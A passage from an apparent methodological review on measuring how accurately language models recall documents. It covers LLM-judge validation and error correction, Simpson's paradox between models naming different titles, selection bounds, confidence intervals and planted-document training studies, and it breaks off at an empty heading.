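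Splitting a document into smaller claims can change the share of claims that are wrong without changing the document-level hallucination rate. "Opened on 14 May 1937" can count as one wrong claim, or as a correct day, a correct month and a wrong year, which lowers the share from one in one to one in three. Splitting can also introduce errors. If the splitter drops "nearly" from the sentence about the flood, the grader will mark a correct recollection as wrong.

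Most of these methods test whether claims are true, so to measure recall they would have to be changed to check claims against the target document alone. Otherwise SAFE would accept the sentence about the plaque if a web search confirmed it. Skipping unverifiable claims is also a mistake. "It is the prettiest bridge on the Ewle" can't be verified as a fact, but anyone with the article can see that the sentence isn't in it.

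### Language models as judges

A language model can check each claim separately, or it can read both texts whole and give one verdict. Either way, it can recognise a paraphrase, which word overlap can't do reliably. However, Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, cites evidence that model judges can fail when the reference conflicts with their prior knowledge. For example, if an article gives the wrong date, a judge might reject a faithful recollection of it.

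Zhang's own experiment compared three designs for a judge. The first split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. The second split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one. The third gave an overall verdict without splitting anything. On a dataset where the incomplete answers contained half of the reference's short answers, three judges identified between 12.5% and 55.5% of those answers as incomplete when they split the answer, and between 74.5% and 95% when they split the reference. For answers that contradicted the reference, splitting the answer worked at least as well as an overall verdict.

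This makes sense because a list of what the model wrote can't contain what it left out. Asking for both lists in one request was less accurate on the incomplete answers than splitting only the reference, so two separate passes look safer. Zhang built the test answers mechanically, and real omissions may be harder to spot. *Beyond Precision* (2026) similarly gives separate scores for how many of a model's claims the evidence supports and how many relevant facts the model covers.

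A judge's grading can also change during a study. Naboulsi's judge labelled 37% of citations as fabricated in the first half of its run and about 49% in the second, although the mix of citations had barely changed. The rate rose when the judge began searching less, but it stayed high after the searching recovered. Naboulsi could not establish the cause. Regrading the same sample of documents at intervals would reveal such a change.

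### Validating a judge with planted errors

To measure how often a judge is wrong, a researcher needs documents whose errors are already known. People can label errors by hand, but it is quicker to insert errors into correct texts and check whether the judge flags them. The researcher also runs the judge on unaltered texts to measure how often it flags errors that aren't there.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *SCIENTIST CREW*, used this method on two language-model auditors in a system that writes scientific papers. In one finished paper, the researchers redirected five citations to works that didn't support the text citing them. They also rewrote six claims to go beyond the evidence, for instance by turning a result on one dataset into a result on both. The auditors flagged all 11 errors in each of three runs. They raised no false alarms on the six untouched citations, and only two across three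 passes over 19 untouched claims.

The claim auditor did worse on errors that nobody had planted. Two people checked five finished papers by hand and found five sentences that claimed too much. The auditor caught three of them and also flagged 24 of the 173 sentences that the people had accepted. Planted errors may be easier to spot, but the samples are also tiny. Catching all six planted errors is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, and repeating the run on the same six errors adds little information.

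Planted errors are therefore most useful when they resemble the real ones. For document recall, that means changing a date, swapping in a designer's name from a similar article, and adding a plausible sentence about a plaque. Deleting sentences would test the omission check. Mishra and colleagues show that errors can be planted at scale. They had language models insert six types of error into passages based on about 30,000 Wikipedia articles, though their purpose was to train an error detector.

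### Correcting for the judge's errors

Validation measures the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of faulty documents it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of clean documents it passes. A researcher can use both to correct the observed rate of faulty documents. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

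Let π be the true content hallucination rate and *p* the rate that the judge reports. The judge flags some faulty documents correctly and some clean ones by mistake, so

*p* = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 25% of documents, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the true share of faulty documents is (0.25 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.8, or 18.75%. At that rate, 300 of 1,600 documents are faulty. The judge flags 270 of them and 130 of the 1,300 clean ones, for a total of 400, or 25%.

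For this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 50%, because most documents are then clean and false alarms outnumber missed errors. The observed rate is too low when the true rate is above 50%. Differences between models also shrink, so a true gap of 10 percentage points shows up as 8.

The corrected rate of 18.75% is still uncertain because Model A had only 60 correctly titled documents. If the researcher measured the judge's accuracy on 100 faulty and 100 clean documents, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 34%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 60 documents, so having the model recall more targets would reduce it far more than labelling more examples for the judge.

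Sensitivity and specificity must also be measured on the same unit as the rate. Suppose a judge correctly passes 90% of clean statements. If its mistakes are independent, it will pass a clean document of five statements only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), because one false alarm fails the whole document. Using 90% in the formula for a document-level rate would then give a badly wrong estimate.

Some observed rates can't be corrected. A judge with 90% specificity should flag at least 10% of documents even if none has a problem, so an observed rate of 8% gives a negative corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. No formula can recover the true rate when an insensitive judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the known problems in customer transactions and flagged nothing on one set. *Bias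 and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, because the denominator is then close to zero.

The most serious risk is probably overestimating the judge's sensitivity. With a specificity of 90% and an observed rate of 25%, a sensitivity of 100% measured on easy planted errors gives a corrected rate of 17%. If the judge catches only 60% of natural errors, the true rate is 30%. Applying one judge's figures to several models also assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on all of them. If one model's errors are subtler, the judge will miss a larger share of them, and that model will look more accurate than it is.

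## How can two models be compared when they recall different titles?

A grader can check a model's content only for the documents that the model named, and two models rarely name the same ones. Models reproduce a text more accurately if it appeared often in their training data. A model that names only famous documents is therefore graded on easier material than one that also names obscure documents. It can have the lower content hallucination rate even if it recalls both famous and obscure documents less accurately.

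### A reversal with 200 documents

Suppose a grader asks two new models, A and B, to recall 100 famous documents and 100 obscure ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that neither model invents titles and that each declines when it can't recall a document.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Famous documents named | 90 | 100 |
| Of these, with a content error | 9 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| Obscure documents named | 10 | 80 |
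| Of these, with a content error | 6 (60%) | 40 (50%) |
| All documents named | 100 | 180 |
| Of these, with a content error | 15 (15%) | 45 (25%) |

Model B has the lower error rate on famous documents and on obscure ones, but its pooled rate is 10 percentage points higher. The pooled rate is an average of the two group rates, weighted by how many documents of each kind the model named:

A: 90/100 × 10% + 10/100 × 60% = 15%

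B: 100/180 × 5% + 80/180 × 50% = 25%

Obscure documents make up 44% of the documents B named and 10% of those A named. B's pooled rate is higher because B recalled 70 more obscure documents than A did.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group vanishes or reverses when the groups are combined. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox*, a treatment has a higher success rate than no treatment among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%), but both rates are 50% overall. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* cites a simulation in which full reversals occurred in only 1.67% of random tables. The paradox is probably more common in comparisons of document recall, because the model with the better memory tends to name more obscure documents, and models make more errors when recalling those.

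### Scoring only the documents both models named

The simplest solution is to compare the two models only on the documents that both named. Suppose B named all 100 documents that A named, and made errors in its versions of eight of them, four famous and four obscure. On this common set, A's error rate is still 15% and B's is 8%, so the ranking reverses.

The drawback is that the grader discards the 80 of B's 180 documents that A couldn't name. Of the documents left, 90% are famous, so the comparison provides little evidence about obscure ones. Adding a third model would probably shrink the common set further. Rates from different pairs of models also aren't comparable, because each pair has its own common set.

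Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on a closely related problem in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If two models give every answer with complete confidence, the more accurate one gets the better calibration score, even though neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

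To remove this advantage, Yang and colleagues compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which kept a median of 78% of the questions. They also tried reweighting the answers and having both models judge the same candidate answers. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of these three methods changed which model won. A recall test will often keep a smaller share of its items, because a document that neither model named has no content to compare.

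### The same problem in medical trials

Statisticians have studied this kind of selection for decades under the name "truncation by death". Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, considers a trial of a drug meant to improve patients' quality of life two years later, but some patients die before then. Rubin's invented example has four kinds of patient, each with a counterpart in document recall.

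| Share of patients | Who survives | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it | Counterpart in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Survive either way | 900 | 700 | Both models name the document |
| 40% | Survive only with the drug | 600 | Undefined | Only one model names it |
| 20% | Survive only without the drug | Undefined | 800 | Only the other model names it |
| 20% | Die either way | Undefined | Undefined | Neither model names it |

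Survivors who took the drug have an average quality of life of (20 × 900 + 40 × 600) / 60 = 700. Survivors who didn't take it average (20 × 700 + 20 × 800) / 40 = 750. Comparing survivors therefore suggests that the drug lowers quality of life by 50 points, but it raises quality of life by 200 points for the only patients who would survive with or without it. The comparison fails because the drug keeps many patients in poor health alive, and their scores lower the average. Model B's obscure documents lower its average in the same way.

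Rubin's remedy is principal stratification, a method that he and Frangakis had published in 2002. It sorts patients into four groups by whether they would survive under each treatment, then measures the drug's effect on quality of life among those who would survive either way. The treatment can affect a patient's survival but not which group the patient belongs to. Scoring the documents that both models named applies the same idea.

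The analogy extends to the cause of the bias. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* gives an example in which a patient's age affects both survival and quality of life. Similarly, a document's fame affects both whether a model names it and whether the model gets the text right.

Each patient receives only one treatment, so a medical researcher can't tell which patients would have survived under both, as *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* points out. The grader of a recall test, however, can run both models on every document and see which documents both models name. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so this set of documents may change from run to run, but the grader can repeat the test.

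This advantage answers part of a criticism in *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* that principal stratification concerns an unknown group of patients and relies on assumptions no experiment could refute. The paper also warns that the group may be small or empty, which can make the result a poor basis for decisions, and this is equally true when the group consists of documents.

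Rubin also insists that a dead patient's quality of life is undefined, not missing, so estimating it makes no sense. The analogy to document recall is weaker here, because when a model fails to name a document, the grader can still supply the title and ask the model for the text.

### Cued recall for every document

Cued recall tests both models on the same documents without discarding any. Suppose the grader supplies all 200 titles and requires a text for each. Both models repeat the texts they already produced. A makes errors in 85 of the 100 documents it hadn't named, and B makes errors in 15 of the 20 it hadn't named. The cued error rates are (15 + 85) / 200, or 50%, for A and (45 + 15) / 200, or 30%, for B.

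But supplying the titles changes the task. A's 50% includes 85 faulty texts that it would never have produced without being given the titles. The title may also help the model recall the text, so the cued rate could be too optimistic for users who describe a document without naming it. And if the models are allowed to decline, each one again determines which documents count, so the grader has to forbid refusals or count them separately.

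Psychologists make a similar choice when they test human memory. In *Does retrieval practice protect memories against the amnesic effects of stress?*, people learned 48 word pairs and took a cued-recall test 48 hours later. The researchers scored the test over all 48 pairs, and again over only the pairs each person had recalled at least once while learning, which focuses the score on pairs the person had actually learned.

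### Weighting by document frequency

A grader who can't run a cued test can calculate each model's rate for each frequency group, then average the group rates using the same weights for both models. If the groups are weighted equally, A's rate is (10% + 60%) / 2, or 35%, and B's is (5% + 50%) / 2, or 27.5%. B has the lower rate in both groups, so its average would be lower with any weights. If each model had the lower rate in one group, the result would depend on the weights, so the grader should choose them in advance, ideally to match the mix of documents that users ask for.

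Weighting keeps every document but makes the result less precise, because half of A's weighted rate depends on just 10 obscure documents. The standard error of that rate, a measure of how much it varies by chance, rises from 3.6 to 7.9 percentage points, so the 7.5-point gap between A and B could easily be due to chance.

The groups may also be too coarse. The 10 obscure documents whose titles A recalled are probably among the easiest of the 100, while B's 80 must include many harder ones, so the comparison within the group still favours A. Finer groups would reduce this bias but leave fewer documents in each. Developers rarely disclose how often a document appeared in the training data, so graders need a substitute, such as the document's citation count.

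Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default for calibration because it keeps the full sample. They weight answers by whether they are correct rather than by frequency. To compare a model that is 80% accurate with one that is 60% accurate, they would count each of the better model's correct answers as 0.75 and each wrong answer as 2, which lowers its weighted accuracy to 60%. Reweighting and using the common set led to the same conclusion about whether to overturn the original ranking in 79% of cases.

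### Joint success and bounds

The joint success rate avoids the selection problem because its denominator is all 200 targets for both models. Model A recalled 85 documents (42.5%) with the right title and error-free text, and model B recalled 135 (67.5%). This gap of 25 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, but it mostly reflects how many titles each model recalled. If 72 of B's 180 texts had contained errors, a content hallucination rate of 40%, B's joint success rate would have been 54%, still higher than A's.

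Economists face the same trade-off when they evaluate job training. A programme could raise wages or help more people find work, but researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, notes that most evaluations therefore study total earnings and count people without jobs as earning zero. Like joint success, total earnings can be measured in every case but combine two effects.

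Lee wanted to estimate the effect of Job Corps, a large US training programme for disadvantaged young people, on wages alone, using a randomised trial. One option was to bound the effect by giving the missing wages the most extreme possible values, but the bounds ran from a 75% fall in wages to an 80% rise, too wide to be useful.

The same method gives bounds for document recall. If A would have reproduced all 100 unnamed documents perfectly, its error rate over all 200 would be 7.5%, and if it would have got them all wrong, 57.5%. B has only 20 unnamed documents, so its bounds are 22.5% and 32.5%. B's range lies within A's, so the bounds don't show which model is better.

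Lee obtained much narrower bounds by assuming that the programme changes employment in only one direction. The method estimates how many extra people have jobs because of the programme, then removes that many people from the top of the wage distribution and, separately, from the bottom. By the end of the four-year follow-up, the results ruled out a wage fall of more than 3.7% or a rise of more than 11.2%.

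Trimming of this kind can help a reader who has only the published counts and can't see which documents two models share. Assume that B named everything that A named. From the totals alone, B could have made anywhere from 0 to 45 errors on the 100 shared documents. The counts for each group lower the maximum to 15, because B made only five errors on famous documents and the shared set contains only 10 obscure ones. A made 15 errors on the shared documents, so B was at least as accurate as A on them.

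### How many documents are enough?

The content hallucination rate often depends on very few documents, a problem that also arises in *EpiK-Eval*. If a model titles 12 documents correctly and three contain errors, its rate is 25%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 53%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives the formula for this interval:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

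Here *p* is the observed rate (0.25), *n* is the number of correctly titled documents (12), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The more common method assumes that the observed rate varies around the true one in a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. It gives an interval of 0.5% to 49.5% for the same data. If the model had made no errors in its 12 documents, the common method would give an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 24%.

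Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the common method of computing confidence intervals, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), on simulated data with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. To estimate a 25% rate to within 5 percentage points, a grader needs about 290 correctly titled documents, which requires about 2,900 targets if the model's title recall is 10%.

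Counting statements instead of documents adds much less independent data than it appears to. Suppose each of the 12 documents has 10 statements, and that every statement is wrong in three documents and correct in the other nine. The error rate is 30 / 120, or 25%. If the grader treats the statements as independent, the standard error is 4 percentage points. But each document is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so there are only 12 independent observations, and the correct standard error is 12.5 points.

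Real documents are less extreme, but the model's errors in recalling them probably cluster too. If the model has confused two similar articles, it may get the designer, the date and the length all wrong. Each sentence it writes also influences the next, so one mistake can lead to others.

Clustered standard errors adjust for this by measuring how strongly results within a group are correlated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated them for reading tests with several related questions per passage. They were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on DROP, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered errors are unreliable in small samples, so an interval based on whole documents is safer when a model has given the correct title for only a few documents.

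Miller also recommends analysing the difference between two models document by document, because models tend to make errors on the same items. On the common set of 100 documents, A made 15 errors and B made eight, a difference of 7 percentage points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 16 points, so the models might be equally accurate. If A's errors include all eight documents that B got wrong, the paired interval is about 2 to 12 points, which suggests that B is more accurate. The software library *evalci* (2026) performs paired and clustered comparisons.

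### Declining the hard titles

A model can lower its content hallucination rate without remembering anything better. If B declined to answer about any of the obscure documents, it would recall only the 100 famous ones, with content errors in five, and its rate would fall from 25% to 5%. Its title recall would also fall, from 90% to 50%. Its joint success rate would fall from 67.5% to 47.5%, because B would lose 40 obscure documents it had recalled without errors, as well as the 40 with errors.

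Abstention has a similar effect in published results. Robertson and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.80% of entities correctly, but Llama's entity-level hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama abstained more often. For question answering, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore requires any report of accuracy on attempted questions to include coverage, the share of questions attempted.

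Declining can be the right choice, since a user may prefer no document to a faulty one. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the question set SimpleQA, suggests a score that allows for this. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. If we apply the same rule to documents, A scores 85 − 15*p* and B scores 135 − 45*p*, so A is ahead only if *p* is above 1.67. But if B declined the obscure documents, it would score 95 − 5*p*, which beats A at any penalty. A user who wants to avoid faulty documents would therefore still do better with B, as long as it answers only for famous ones.

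*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applied penalties of this kind to the SimpleQA results of eight older models. With a penalty of 1, OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first. With a penalty of 2, it fell to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had left 75% of questions unattempted, came first. A model that answered nothing would again have done well, because its score of zero would beat all eight at both penalties. The penalty therefore has to reflect how much harm an error does, and coverage still has to be reported alongside the score.

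Test questions that a model should decline to answer can also change a ranking. *MARO* (2026) compared systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, using 90 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones. On the answerable questions, two systems scored about 0.1 points higher than a third, on a scale from 0 to 2. Over all 100 questions, they scored slightly lower than the third system because it earned full credit for refusing all 10 unanswerable questions. It also refused 18 or 19 of the answerable questions in each run. All these differences were small enough to be due to chance, but they illustrate why a recall test that includes invented titles should score those titles separately from real ones.

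### The minimum to report

Evaluators should publish separate counts for each frequency group, along with the title-matching rule, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of runs. The table gives the results for models A and B, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents (*N*), famous + obscure | 100 + 100 | 100 + 100 |
| Requests declined | 100 | 20 |
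| Documents produced (*R*) | 100 | 180 |
| Correct titles (*T*), famous + obscure | 90 + 10 | 100 + 80 |
| Correct titles with a content error (*E*), famous + obscure | 9 + 6 | 5 + 40 |
| Title recall | 50% | 90% |
| Title precision | 100% | 100% |
| Content hallucination rate | 15% (9–23%) | 25% (19–32%) |
| The same, with equal weight for famous and obscure | 35% (± 15 points) | 27.5% (± 6 points) |
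| The same, on the 100 documents both models named | 15% (9–23%) | 8% (4–15%) |
| Error rate in cued recall, if tested | 50% (43–57%) | 30% (24–37%) |
| Joint success rate | 42.5% (36–49%) | 67.5% (61–74%) |

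## What do experiments with planted documents show?

If a model garbles a real article, a grader usually can't tell how well it should have done, because the model may have trained on forty copies of the article, one, or none. The model may also have learned the same facts from another page, so even a correct sentence is weak evidence that it recalled this particular text. Researchers avoid these problems by training a model on invented documents about people and events that don't exist. They then have the exact text and control how often the model trains on it, and the model should have had no chance to learn the contents anywhere else.

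For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write news articles, blog posts and other web-style documents about invented events. They then gave models the start of each document and asked for its last 50 tokens (words or parts of words). Before training on the documents, the models almost never got the ending exactly right. After many passes through the training set, they could reproduce endings from it, but they still almost never reproduced the endings of similar documents kept out of training.

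### The same stories, whole and in pieces

*EpiK-Eval* introduced planted documents as a test of document recall in 2023. Prato and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can combine facts it learned from separate texts. They wrote templates for 18 kinds of question, such as how often something happened or which of two events came first, and filled each template 100 times. This gave them 1,800 stories, averaging just under four sentences. They also split every story into single sentences, each with its own title, such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 1/3", which made 6,800 segments.

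The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model, meaning they continued training the finished model on new text. One copy trained on the whole stories and the other on the segments. Both also trained on sample answers about other stories, which taught them to recite the story first, add a line of reasoning if the question needed one, and then answer. The models came from three older families (Google's T5 and Flan-T5, and Meta's OPT), and none had more than about 3 billion parameters.

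One test question is how many times a character called Kozma went fishing. In the story, Kozma fishes on Monday, Wednesday and Friday and hikes on Tuesday and Saturday. A model trained on segments left out the Saturday hike and added one on Thursday. *EpiK-Eval*'s hallucination rate is the share of recalled sentences that contain an error, so the rate for this answer is 20% (one sentence in five). The missing Saturday hike doesn't count as an error.

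On the training items, the error rate was at most 0.2% for every model. On the test questions, it was only slightly higher for models trained on whole stories, but much higher for models trained on segments. Larger models made fewer errors in both groups, but the gap remained. Prato and colleagues estimate that a model trained on segments would need 172 billion parameters to recall as well as an 80-million-parameter model trained on whole stories. This estimate extrapolates to nearly 60 times the size of their largest model and assumes that the improvement with size doesn't level off.

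When prompted with a title it had trained on, the model returned the right sentence almost every time. This rules out the simplest explanation for its errors, that the segments never got into the weights. The errors appeared when a question replaced the title and the model had to collect several sentences it had only seen separately. A low error rate on title prompts therefore doesn't guarantee a low one when a user asks for the same text in another way.

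The rate also isn't conditioned on a title the model chose, because the question identifies the story by naming Kozma and the model recites the text without first giving a title. If it recited another character's week with Kozma's name in it, the grader would record a series of content errors, even though the model had recalled the wrong document.

### Which step fails?

A wrong final answer could come from bad recall, bad reasoning or a mistake in the last step, so Prato and colleagues also scored the three steps in sequence. They scored the reasoning only if the model had recalled the whole story correctly, and the final answer only if the recall and the reasoning were both correct.

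Nearly all the difference between the two kinds of training was in recall. When recall was correct, models trained on segments did slightly better than the others at reasoning and at the final answer. Prato and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the segment-trained models recalled correctly in far fewer answers, and small samples vary a lot.

Selection probably contributes too, because the stories that a weak model recalls perfectly are likely to be the easy ones, and the templates differ greatly in difficulty. For the question about which days someone worked from home, the story lists one to three days out of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Once the name is known, only seven stories are possible, so a model that remembers nothing could sometimes guess the right one. Kozma's template has 1,512 possible stories. Scoring the reasoning only after correct recall therefore compares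 the two kinds of model on different stories. Comparing content hallucination rates has the same problem when two models name different titles.

The breakdown is still useful for explaining a single model's results. After training on whole stories, the largest T5 model answered fewer questions correctly than smaller versions did. The breakdown shows that its recall was fine and that the lower score came from the later steps.

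### Recalling a whole diary

The 2025 diary study kept the titles in the model's output, so it is closer to a test of titles and content. Prato and colleagues invented 1,000 to 64,000 diarists per dataset and gave each diarist one to eight entries. Each entry was a separate training document with a numbered title and one to eight lines such as "Time: Morning". The model had to recall all of a diarist's entries in order, and an answer passed only if it had the right number of entries and every line was correct.

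The researchers trained the models on a mix of all the diary entries and worked answers for 90% of the diarists, then tested them on half of the remaining diarists. They had first tried teaching the entries before the task, but the models forgot the entries.

An all-or-nothing score can't distinguish a faulty entry from a missing one, so the study uses a measure called document accuracy. Among the recalled entries that are also in the target answer, this is the share whose text has no errors. One minus document accuracy is therefore a content hallucination rate.

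Suppose Tom wrote three entries, but the model produces four and gets the weather wrong in the second. The answer fails under the all-or-nothing score. With separate scores, title recall is 3/3, title precision is 3/4 and document accuracy is 2/3, so the content hallucination rate is 33%.

This calculation depends on how the grader pairs entries, which Prato and colleagues don't specify. They can't have paired entries by exact text, because every paired entry would then be correct. The natural reading is that they paired entries by numbered title, so if the model writes "Tom's Diary Entry 2", the grader would compare the text with Tom's real second entry. Pairing by position would give the same result unless the model skipped or repeated a number. A missing line probably also counts as an error, which would make one minus document accuracy somewhat higher than a rate that excludes omissions.

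The titles are also unusually easy to produce. The request supplies the diarist's name and the numbers count up from one, so the model only has to stop at the right number.

The hardest part for models was stopping after the right number of entries. With enough scale, the entries they produced were mostly error-free and had the right number of lines. Document accuracy didn't fall as entries got longer, and diaries with eight entries were no harder to recall than diaries with one. But smaller models produced a seemingly random number of entries, sometimes too few and sometimes adding ones that the diarist never wrote.

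Prato and colleagues also tried starting the answer for the model. When they gave it the second entry without the first, it continued with the third and fourth. When they gave it the last entry followed by the first, it continued in order for a while, then skipped some. So the models had learned the order of the entries as well as their texts, at least in the OPT and Pythia families, which were the ones tested this way on the largest dataset.

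### Good entries, wrong number

Results for three small models on the dataset with 32,000 diarists show how much the all-or-nothing score can miss. The table gives the share of 1,600 test diaries that each model recalled exactly, so these figures are not document accuracies. The researchers trained each model twice, once from its published weights and once from random weights.

| Starting weights | OPT-125M | Pythia-70M | Flan-T5 Small |
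|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 91.9% | 21.6% | 13.1% |
| Random | 82.2% | 45.5% | 12.1% |

An average diary has about 20 lines, so OPT-125M's 92% is a strong result for a model with 125 million parameters. Pythia-70M did twice as well when trained from random weights as it did from its pretrained weights, which suggests that its earlier training, rather than its design, limited its performance.

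Flan-T5 Small may have learned the diary entries despite its low scores. The test set had equal numbers of diarists with one entry, two entries and so on up to eight, so a model that recalled every entry perfectly but chose the number of entries without regard to the diarist would get 12.5% of the diaries right. Both of Flan-T5 Small's scores are within a percentage point of that, a difference small enough to be chance variation on 1,600 questions.

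This doesn't prove that Flan-T5 Small's entries were perfect, but another result also suggests that they were. When the researchers merged each diarist's entries into one training document, every Flan-T5 model reached near-perfect accuracy. The text was the same, but the models no longer had to determine how many documents there were. If that was what caused the earlier failures, Flan-T5 Small had a very low content hallucination rate even though it failed on 87% of diaries.

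### Wrong text or wrong document?

The two studies seem to disagree about where models go wrong. *EpiK-Eval* found errors in the content, with models reciting false sentences about a story the question had identified. In the diary study, the content was mostly correct, and the problem was which documents the models produced.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a document. If the document is Kozma's whole story, the Thursday hike is a content error. But the model that produced it was trained on single sentences, each with its own title. Relative to that training set, the hike could be the wrong text for "Part 4/5" or an invented extra document. A grader can't tell which, because the answer format drops the segment titles. In the diary study, the answers keep the titles, so a grader can see that an invented fifth entry is an extra one.

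*EpiK-Eval* checked whether models recited the right number of sentences, and found that the lengths of recalled and true stories were similarly distributed. But the check compares lengths only across all stories together, so a model that picked each story's length at random, in the right proportions, would pass. The counting failure from the diary study could therefore also be present in *EpiK-Eval*, where the resulting errors would be recorded as false sentences.

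Counting can't be the whole explanation, because some of the *EpiK-Eval* errors don't involve it. For example, the story that swapped two of a traveller's cities had the right number of sentences. The number of sample answers may account for some of the remaining difference. *EpiK-Eval* gave its models 1,800, while the diary study gave between about 900 and 57,600. For OPT models above the smallest size, the gap between separate and merged documents narrowed as the dataset grew. With more examples, the *EpiK-Eval* models might have made fewer content errors too.

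I would put more weight on the diary study on the narrow question of whether a correctly titled text is accurate, because it is the only one of the two that scores text under a title the model wrote.

On the broader question of what happens when a model draws on several texts at once, *EpiK-Eval* reports more varied errors and uses a better range of questions.

### How far do these results carry?

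The planted texts are much simpler than real documents. A diary entry draws on eight attributes with two possible values each, so a one-line entry has only 16 possible texts. The template is too simple for a model to misquote a diarist, misattribute an idea or drop a qualifier such as "nearly".

The finding that longer entries had no more errors also covers a very narrow range of lengths. If each line had an independent 0.5% chance of error, 3.9% of eight-line entries would contain an error, which is hard to tell from 0.5% on a graph. Of 100-line documents, 39% would. Prato and colleagues expect that much longer documents might cause problems.

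Few real documents are repeated as often as the planted ones in *EpiK-Eval*, which trained each model for 360,000 steps of 50 texts. With 3,600 texts in the whole-story training set, that is up to 5,000 passes over every story. The diary study also relied on repeated fine-tuning, and Prato and colleagues acknowledge that this overfits the models to the task. They didn't test whether the models could still write ordinary language afterwards. They suggest putting the planted documents into the original training data of a much larger model, which they lacked the resources to do.

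Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Hubble*, though not with a diary task. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted book passages, invented biographies and other texts at random points. They also randomly assigned how many times each text appeared, from 0 to 256. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus in total.

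How well a model memorised a text depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appeared once was easier to extract from a model trained on less text. Models could also forget a text that appeared only early in training. These effects complicate comparisons that group documents by frequency, because two models may have trained on the same number of copies of an article but had very different chances of retaining it.

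### More realistic documents and a missing control

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote their web-style documents partly because templates are artificial. They mixed the documents into ordinary web text at a rate of 5% and used Llama and Gemma models with up to 8 billion parameters. At rates of 50% and 100%, the models seemed only to memorise the wording.

The models could memorise a text's wording without learning its facts equally well. They memorised structured fact sheets about the events almost immediately, but training on the sheets improved their answers to multiple-choice questions less than training on varied articles did. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because there were fewer sheets and the models trained on each one more times.

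Accuracy also rose on questions about invented events that the researchers had left out of training, which is more worrying for this kind of experiment. The models had apparently learned what documents in this collection tend to be like, which helped them choose plausible answers. Some apparent recall of a planted document may therefore be good guessing. Researchers can correct for this by scoring the same model on comparable documents it didn't train on and subtracting that score from its score on the planted ones.

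The effect of such a control is easy to see in an experiment that scored titles and answers separately. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, trained Qwen-2.5 models on titled documents, some of them fictional, and then asked closed-book questions. The model had to answer and name the document that the answer came from. These are the results of the 7-billion-parameter model on the fictional documents:

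| Training | Correct answers | Citations naming the right document |
|---|---|---|
| None on the documents | 24.2% | 0.9% |
| Documents with the title added at the end | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| The same, plus practice linking titles and facts | 31.9% | 24.4% |

The model scored 24.8% after training on the documents and almost as well without that training (top row), so nearly all of those correct answers must have come from guessing, general knowledge or a lenient grader. The title score has a much lower baseline, so it is a better sign that the model learned something about a particular document.

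The practice material was synthetic questions and answers. Some questions named a document and asked about its contents, and others asked for facts along with the titles that supported them. Huang and colleagues also restricted the model's citations to titles in the collection, so the model couldn't invent a title, and every wrong citation named another document in the collection.

Repetition alone didn't help the model name a document when it had only a question and its own answer. With more passes over the documents, its success at this task fell from 7.8% to 6.0%, while its success at naming a document from its full text rose from 27.0% to 74.6%. As in *EpiK-Eval*, the model had stored the link between title and text but could use it only with the kind of prompt it had trained on.

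### Titles that give the content away

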